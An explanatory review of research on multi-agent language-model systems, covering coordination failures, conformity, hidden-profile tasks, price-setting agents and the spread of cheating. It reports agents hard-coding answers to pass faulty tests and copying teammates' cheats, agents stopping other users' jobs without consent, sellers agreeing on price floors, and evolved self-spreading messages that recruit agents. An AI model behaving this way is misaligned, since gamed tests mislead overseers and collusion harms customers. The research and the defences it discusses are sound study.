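Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. With 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, mainly because the typical agent avoided conflicts by keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its requests while its agents also collaborated relatively often on shared code, though code sharing was low for every model.

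None of the swarms made a good game. The games didn't run at a speed people could follow, and their interfaces were baffling. Anthropic tried one prompt that set up teams for programming, art and play-testing, and another that made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but neither made much difference.

Anthropic says the games were poor because the models have poor taste in game design and need a lot of human direction. This probably also explains why the new roles didn't help. A chief executive running on the same model has the same taste as its staff, and an agent doesn't learn from its job title what makes a game enjoyable or which version of a shared file is current. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so several may start on the same piece of work.

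### Sorting the failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a widely used list of what goes wrong in such teams. They studied 150 records of agents at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- **System design:** an agent disobeys the task or its role, repeats steps, loses track of the conversation, or doesn't know when to stop.
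- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent restarts the conversation, doesn't ask about something unclear, drifts off the task, withholds information, ignores a teammate's input, or acts against its own reasoning.
- **Verification:** the team stops too early, doesn't check the result properly, or approves a wrong one.

Annotators who sorted failures with this list largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is calculated as *(a − c)/(1 − c)*, where *a* is how often the annotators agree and *c* is how often they would agree by chance. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed 94% of the time.

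The full dataset has more than 1,600 records, but they come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents make each mistake. Many of the failures, such as repeating a step or skipping a check, can also happen to an agent working alone, so counting them doesn't show how many resulted from teamwork.

CooperBench isolates that effect better by giving the same work to a pair of agents and to a single agent. It has 652 coding tasks, each with two features that may conflict. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. Pairs used up to a fifth of their budget on messages, which reduced code conflicts but not failures. CooperBench attributes 42% of failures to wrong expectations about the partner, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

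### When every agent has a different user

In all these teams, the agents worked on one job for one client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource. The users' requests compete but leave room for compromise, unlike the contradictory instructions that led Anthropic's coding agents to attack one another's work.

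The researchers built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. They compared teams with a coordinator, which is one agent that serves every user. These are the results for the two Claude models when team members could send messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

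| Environment | What the users share | Opus 5, coordinator / team | Sonnet 5, coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A budget of tokens for research jobs | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 |
| Merge queue | Testing machines before a software release | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 84 / 71 | 74 / 65 |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. MAMUBench, the benchmark based on this work, contains all the scenarios from the environments other than the merge queue, 74 in total.

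With the shared token budget, many agents in the larger teams never did anything. In teams of four, 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents and 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 25% and 10% did, respectively. Every agent may be waiting for someone else to set priorities, a failure that does not clearly fit anywhere in Cemri and colleagues' list. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when some users fare badly.

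Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped here. Paliskara and colleagues told the lead to get the most value from the budget, and teams with any version of the lead did better than the team without one. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, the team outperformed even the coordinator in groups of four and eight, though not sixteen. This lead had a clear standard for choosing between jobs, which the chief executive of the game-building swarm seems to have lacked.

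In the merge queue, teams lacked the order of priority they needed. They merged changes in order of value in only 19–49% of the pairs the researchers checked, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. When a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order, and the lead announced which change to drop, teams reached 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order but no lead.

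The clinic had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. A run counted as a success if the urgent patient got a slot in time and the displaced patient got a new one. Dividing a patient's details among several calls widened the gap between the team and the coordinator for most models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team succeeded in 57% of these cases and the coordinator in 93%. When one call contained all the details, the team succeeded in 93% and the coordinator in 97%.

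However, in 57% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed when the details were scattered, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact and still didn't book. Opus 5's teams also did better without messages, using only the calendar and shared patient notes (81%, against 70% with messages).

Clearer instructions fixed much of this. The researchers told the agents to book a visit the same day, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than the rates for their coordinators. Only the teams got these instructions, so the results don't show that a team would beat a coordinator given the same ones.

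The personal assistants failed mostly because of timing. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request, but in only 47–67% did it have the message in view when it acted. It often ordered first and read its messages afterwards. Agents also overrode one another's edits in roughly two thirds to three quarters of team runs, and they made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude runs. Claude itself identified those claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

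Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference here. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with this rule, 47% honoured the request, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%, and the same block raised it from 30% to 62% for Sonnet 5. This fix belongs in the shared ordering platform, so it works even if no user's agent is in charge.

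That is a practical advantage over a coordinator, which has to see every user's request. Colleagues sharing a budget might accept sharing their requests, but competing firms probably wouldn't. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that when people's agents just happen to meet, there may be nobody to appoint a lead.

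## Identical choices, false consensus and the spread of cheating

Suppose 30 of the 40 agents on a project use the same faulty shortcut. They may all run on one model and have found the shortcut separately. They may have noticed that most agents were using it and done the same. Or they may have picked it up from reading teammates' code. The result looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. Cutting off contact between the agents would stop them from copying one another or following a majority, but it wouldn't change habits that come from sharing a model.

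Experimenters can separate these causes by controlling what each agent sees. If agents agree without contact, the cause must be something they shared from the start, such as their model or prompt. To measure majority-following, researchers keep the model and question fixed and change only how many other agents appear on each side. To measure copying, they give agents the same task but show one agent's work to only some of them. Without that control, it is hard to tell whether contact changed the agents' behaviour. Anderson, for instance, suspects that agents in one real incident found a message board full of exploits only because they were already exploring how to cheat.

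### Copies that make the same choice

When Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs had no contact, so they can't have copied the title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

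Identical choices do more damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Similarity between the agents may not fully explain the flood of requests. Any agent has a better chance of getting a free slot if it sends requests more often, so agents running on different models might have done the same.

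A smaller example shows what sameness adds. Four agents share a machine with two slots, and each requests a slot half the time. If they decide independently, three or four of them make a request in 5 of 16 cases, so demand exceeds capacity 31% of the time. If they all reason identically, either all four request a slot or none do. Average demand is still two, but now the machine has too many requests half the time and stands idle the other half. For *N* agents that each make a request with probability *p*, and whose decisions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

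*Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]*

In the example, the variance rises from 1 to 4 as the correlation ρ goes from 0 to 1. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested groups of three or four agents on this kind of problem. With four agents and two slots, smaller models such as Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

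Mori and Johnson say that the agents formed "tribes", but a clustering algorithm produced these groups afterwards. Across all their experiments, 48% of agents made requests in most rounds, 25% seldom did, and 27% were in between. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know who else was playing. Many of the differences between agents came from personalities that the researchers had written into the prompts. For example, 73% of the agents with an optimistic personality ended up in the cluster that made the most requests.

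The coin-flip comparison also makes the agents look worse than they were. The prompt told them to maximise their own points. An agent gained a point by making a request when there was no overload, or by holding back when there was one, and otherwise lost a point. If each of the other three agents makes a request with probability *p*, both choices are equally good when

*(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³*

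The left side is the chance that at most one of the others makes a request, and the right side is the chance that all three do. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.65, which produces an overload about 57% of the time. The smaller models therefore played close to the equilibrium for self-interested players, and only the larger models clearly did worse. Overloads in 72.5% of rounds also require an average of at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2, requests per round, so the larger models must have made too many requests whether or not their choices were correlated. Because personalities and other settings also varied between runs, the study is weak evidence that larger models coordinate worse.

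A rota would solve the four-agent problem, with two agents using the machine in odd rounds and two in even rounds. Identical agents need something to tell them apart before they can follow a rota, such as numbered names or a random draw. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

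### Following the majority

Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reported on a study in which large groups of agents settled on one of two meaningless options. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) is the original study. *Science Advances* published it in August 2026, but the ten models it used date from 2023 and 2024.

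Each agent started with one of two options, labelled with letters such as "k" and "z". One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and weren't offered a reward or asked to agree. Models often prefer one letter, so the researchers kept swapping the labels at random to stop a shared preference from consistently pushing the group towards the same option.

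Let *m* be the first option's lead as a share of the group, so that a 30–20 split among 50 agents gives *m* = 0.2. For nearly all the models, the chance that the next agent chose the first option was close to

*P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]*

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With β at 3, a 60% majority attracts the next agent 77% of the time, so it tends to grow. With β at 0.5, it attracts the next agent only 55% of the time and tends to shrink. Majorities grow from an even split only when β is above 1. Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

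For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how many agents could agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence for groups this large is thin. The preprint's measurements of how long agreement takes include only one complete run with 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents, and the preprint infers Claude's limit from β.

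Following the majority was also easy here because the agents had no other information and nothing to lose. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Agents find it harder to agree when they have to choose a value themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups had to settle on a number, and no agent had a stake in which one. The groups often failed, especially the larger ones, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time.

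Majority-following can also keep a group in a position its members wouldn't otherwise choose. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a term *h* for the model's own preference:

*P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]*

Fitting both β and *h* separates the preference that copies share from the pull of the majority. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group already holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time, so the second opinion keeps its majority.

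Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when most of them had started on the other side. But when they had to choose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, a large enough starting majority for either side could win. After De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds, the group switched sides on this question and didn't switch back when those agents left. Such an attack would take a lot of resources, since it means adding 35 agents to a group of 50. The researchers call such a group "misaligned", meaning that it has gone against its own leaning, not that its opinion is wrong.

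### When the group misses what one member knows

A false consensus is more serious when there is a right answer and the group's members hold the facts needed to find it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. In an example from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, four agents choose between three places of shelter. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

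| Agent | Fact that only this agent has |
|---|---|
| A | The river is just below the bridge |
| B | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| C | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| D | A massive fire is blocking the truck |

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. No agent can work this out alone, and none knows that the others have different information.

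Anthropic gave similar tasks to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed two options, such as two possible investments, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, Claude Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

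Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups gained less from discussion. In tests with GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts before the discussion. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could combine the facts but had not been bringing them up. When each agent only had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, accuracy still rose to 80% and 73%. Failure to share facts therefore explains more of the false consensus than blind conformity does. However, in the first test the agents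 shared their facts before any majority had formed, so it doesn't show whether a lone agent could have overturned one.

Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, recognising a source that shouldn't be trusted. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might lie. When that rate was set higher, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

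Making an agent more sceptical of everyone would help it in the lying test but hurt it in the hidden-profile test. Suppose the evidence so far favours option X by 3 to 1, and then one source reports in favour of Y. If the listener believes that the source is right 90% of the time, the report counts 9 to 1 for Y. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of Y, and the listener switches. A more sceptical listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is reporting at random. The same report then counts only 7 to 3 for Y, which leaves the odds at 9 to 7 in favour of X, so the listener doesn't switch. This protects it from a liar, but it also stays with X when the source is an honest agent that has the deciding fact.

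When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to be adversarial, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judging each source separately should work better than trusting all sources more or less. In the lying test, for example, contradictions with the other scouts eventually expose the liar. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so a model doesn't have to give up one skill to gain the other.

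### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether seeing one agent cheat leads others to cheat. Its 17 preregistered experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round. About 80% of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each programming problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions banned code written to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. A cheating agent wrote code that checked for the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where the label "accepted" meant the code had passed the visible tests.

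In live teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. This comparison can't separate copying from sameness, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its identical teammates. Vaid therefore ran another experiment that gave agents the same problems and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file. These are the percentages of agents that cheated:

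| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Copying therefore has a large effect, though for GPT-5.6 Luna it is smaller than the live comparison suggests. Many Luna agents cheated without an example to copy because a sentence in the prompt said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and a prompt without the sentence.

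An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing it a method that works. Vaid tested this by changing the label but not the code. With a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Approval therefore matters, but the method probably does too, since most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

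Agents that had cheated were also more likely to cheat again. On a new problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated. When the planted honest agents in the network stayed silent, the share of cheaters reached 30% after three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures come from one problem. On a second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Some of the cheating may have been a reaction to failure rather than copying. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after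 seeing six honest teammates fail but no cheating.

The only Claude model in the study, Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A month earlier, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) had reported almost the reverse order in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They showed models code from a smaller model that had learned to hack its tests during training. After seeing ten examples from other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same trick in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

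The trick was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes, and a model could mistake it for ordinary testing code. A cruder trick, which ended the program before a failure could register, spread to only 19% of Opus 4.7's submissions. The two studies used different kinds of cheat and different versions of Claude, so they don't support a general ranking of developers.

Tricks spread more easily when honest work often fails. In a simplified version of the model by Hu and colleagues, each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed, and a small share *x* of these are hacks. About *kx* of the agents see a hack, and a fraction θ of those agents copy it. If honest attempts pass at a rate *u*, the share of hacks among the next passing submissions is about

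*(kθ/u) · x*

so hacks multiply when *kθ/u* is above 1. With *k* at 5 and θ at 0.1, they die out if honest attempts pass 80% of the time but double each round, at first, if honest attempts pass 25% of the time. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several models kept passing them on after the original source had left. Shared stores of successful work carry the same risk, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that spread through a library of accepted proofs.

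### Limiting the spread

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, but their effect depended on timing. After a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the file contained an unlabelled cheat, and 82% did if the cheat was labelled "accepted". When one of six teammates had cheated and the file had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. A note beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, so that cheats are never labelled "accepted".

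Messages designed to make agents pass them on seem easier to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve messages that urged agents to adopt a belief or take an action and then persuade others to do the same. The most effective messages spread through chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. But when an agent's standing instructions included a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas, the agent was almost completely immune, even to messages evolved to overcome the warning. In many cases, it also persuaded the agent carrying the message to delete it from its own instructions.

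Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every message that told agents to take an action, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful messages spread less than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also failed to evolve a text-only message that could spread through posts on a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no evidence of very successful spread on the real site. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

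Their results are less reassuring about cheating. Every agent in Vaid's experiments already had written instructions not to cheat, yet most still copied an accepted cheat. A self-spreading message has to persuade an agent to take up an unrelated goal and recruit others, which makes it easier to recognise. A cheat helps an agent finish the job it already has, and can spread without persuasion if other agents can see the code.

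Code review can stop some cheats from reaching the user. Hu and colleagues found fewer hacks in the delivered work when the coding agent or a separate verifier checked the code, although verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. To protect the other agents too, a team may need to hide rejected code from them, which Vaid proposes testing.

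## Collusion on prices

Collusion between sellers is explicit if they state an agreement and tacit if they only act as though they had one. Both kinds result in supracompetitive prices, which are higher than independent competition would produce.

In Bertrand competition, sellers compete by setting prices. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 90 buyers each want one unit, will pay up to 16 for it, and choose the cheapest seller. Prices are whole numbers, and sellers that tie for cheapest share the buyers equally. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 units and earns 30 × 6 = 180 a round. A seller that drops to 15 attracts all 90 buyers and earns 90 × 5 = 450. Undercutting stays profitable until everyone charges 11. Each seller then earns 30, and a further cut to 10 would earn nothing.

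When the rounds repeat, a grim trigger strategy can hold the price at 16, just as it can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here the rivals answer any undercut by pricing at cost for ever, so the undercutter earns 450 once and nothing afterwards. If a seller gives the next round's profit a weight of *d* relative to this round's, staying at 16 is worth 180/(1 − *d*). Undercutting is therefore unprofitable when

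*180/(1 − d) ≥ 450*

which means that *d* must be at least 0.6. With *n* sellers, each earns 540/*n* at the high price and the threshold becomes 1 − 1.2/*n*, or 0.4 for two sellers and 0.76 for five. If the rivals notice only half of all undercuts, three sellers need a *d* of 0.75. In theory, then, collusion is easiest for a few patient sellers who can see one another's prices.

### High prices without messages

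In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, could learn to keep prices high without communicating, but such programs need long and costly training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the founding study of language models as price-setters, tested whether an off-the-shelf language model would also keep prices high without communicating.

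They used the market from the Q-learning work, in which two sellers offer slightly different products. A cheaper seller gains customers but doesn't take all of them. At prices *p₁* and *p₂*, seller 1 sells

*q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)]*

units, each of which costs it $1. The competitive price, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is $1.47 and earns each seller about $22. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is $1.92 and earns each about $34.

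Both sellers ran on GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices, its own sales and its own profits for the previous 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

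The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise its user's long-run profit. The first added that it should avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged about $1.69 with the second and were substantially higher with the first, bringing profits close to the monopoly level. Agents with the first prompt also knew, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second prompt didn't lower prices by supplying new information.

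The agents' plans suggest that fear of a price war was one cause. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in those plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this fear affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 3.9 cents on average. Inserting a plan to undercut the rival instead lowered it by 3.8 cents. Both changes also erased the agent's notes on what it had learned, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects were small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

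In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect therefore persisted after two years of model development, though GPT-5.2 profited less from it than GPT-4 had.

### Adding a private channel

In a pricing game that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three to eight sellers bought stock at the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one had argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

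Without a direct way to communicate, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than agreeing on a price floor. Competing sellers may also charge identical prices, as the three sellers do when they have driven the price down to 11. Anthropic doesn't say how high the matched prices were, so we can't tell how much the customers lost.

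### How easily collusion breaks down

In the studies so far, the sellers were nearly identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when they differ. They used the same kind of market and mainly a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs for each condition. A patient agent's prompt gave the next round's profit a weight of 0.95, and a short-sighted agent's prompt gave it no weight. A smaller set of tests, with five runs each, used GPT-5-mini. These are the average prices, with the difference from the competitive price in brackets:

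| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| One runs on a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 (+21%) | Not tested |
| Both patient, told not to collude | Not tested | $1.04 (−29%) |

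For DeepSeek-R1, differences between the agents in patience or data removed more than half of the price increase. When one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, it tended to hold its own price steady, and its better-informed rival undercut it. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow.

The instruction about patience has to be strong to have this effect. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 only that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, its prices stayed at about $1.69 and its plans mentioned price wars more often.

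Collusion looks less fragile in the GPT-5-mini results. Unequal sellers charged less than two patient ones, but their prices were above the monopoly price of $1.92. Two sellers charging $2.31 lose so many customers that they capture only about 14% of the extra profit available from colluding, whereas at $2.00 they would capture about 96%. In this case, the difference in patience helped customers a little and probably helped the sellers a lot.

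More sellers also made it harder to settle on a common price. Two DeepSeek-R1 sellers took about 195 rounds on average and four took 542, while five had not settled after 1,000. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compare every market with the two-seller competitive price, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. Compared with the competitive price for the same number of sellers, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%, so the five sellers still charged more than the competitive price even though they hadn't agreed on a common one.

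A Q-learning rival also disrupted coordination. The pairs never settled, and the lower of their final prices was 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. Evidence from real markets with older pricing software gives some support to the idea that collusion needs similar sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted such software.

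### Markets with different models

Competing firms will often buy agents built on different companies' models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in one market and varied the mix of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All four models are cheap and ran with little or no reasoning. Each mix had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the sellers couldn't communicate.

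Lee measured collusion by profit, using

*Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)*

where *π* is the sellers' average profit, *πᴺ* is their profit at the competitive price and *πᴹ* is their profit at the monopoly price. A score of 0% means that they earned no more than competing sellers would, and 100% means that they earned as much as a monopolist that owned all four. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

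| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

Mixing models didn't reliably lower profits. Sellers in mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average, compared with 40% in single-model markets, a difference that chance could explain. The opening price seems to matter more. Gemini always began at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50. Both adjusted for about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices. The market with one seller of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the evidence for the other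 individual mixes is weak given the number of comparisons.

When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini did more to keep the price up but earned less. It charged $1.85 on average, while DeepSeek charged $1.79. The six-cent gap was enough for DeepSeek to capture 87% of the monopoly gain per seller, compared with 59% for Gemini.

The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager et al., 2026) compared two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In the first, each agent chose a price every round after reading the full record, including its rival's prices, and pairs of these agents kept prices high. In the second, each agent read a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and gave probabilities for a range of prices, and the software drew prices using those probabilities.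 Pairs of these agents moved close to the competitive price.

To find out which difference was responsible, Bichler and colleagues switched to a market like the one Fish and colleagues had used and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices the most, though the five runs of each version varied widely. This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one seller can't see the other's.

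The two studies of mixed markets also agree that one high-priced agent can keep prices high across the whole market. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that didn't, the first sometimes set a high price and the second learned to stay just below it. The first then briefly cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. A conventional learning algorithm exploited an LLM agent's high price more fully. It priced a step or two below the LLM agent and took 71% of the profits, and the LLM agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

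### Collusion or poor pricing?

A high price doesn't prove collusion, because a seller may simply be bad at finding the most profitable price. Lee's GPT sellers, for example, charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than competitors would. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, and prices in most of these markets drifted upwards. In 4 of 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers made the expensive mistake of staying at their opening price of $3.00, which they described as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

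One test for collusion is to tell the sellers to ignore the future. If they keep prices high only because they fear losing future profits, they should then compete. DeepSeek-R1 did so in Keppo and colleagues' study, with prices falling from $1.80 to $1.47. GPT-5-mini also responded to the instruction, but it overshot in both directions, and its price fell to $1.05, where a seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit.

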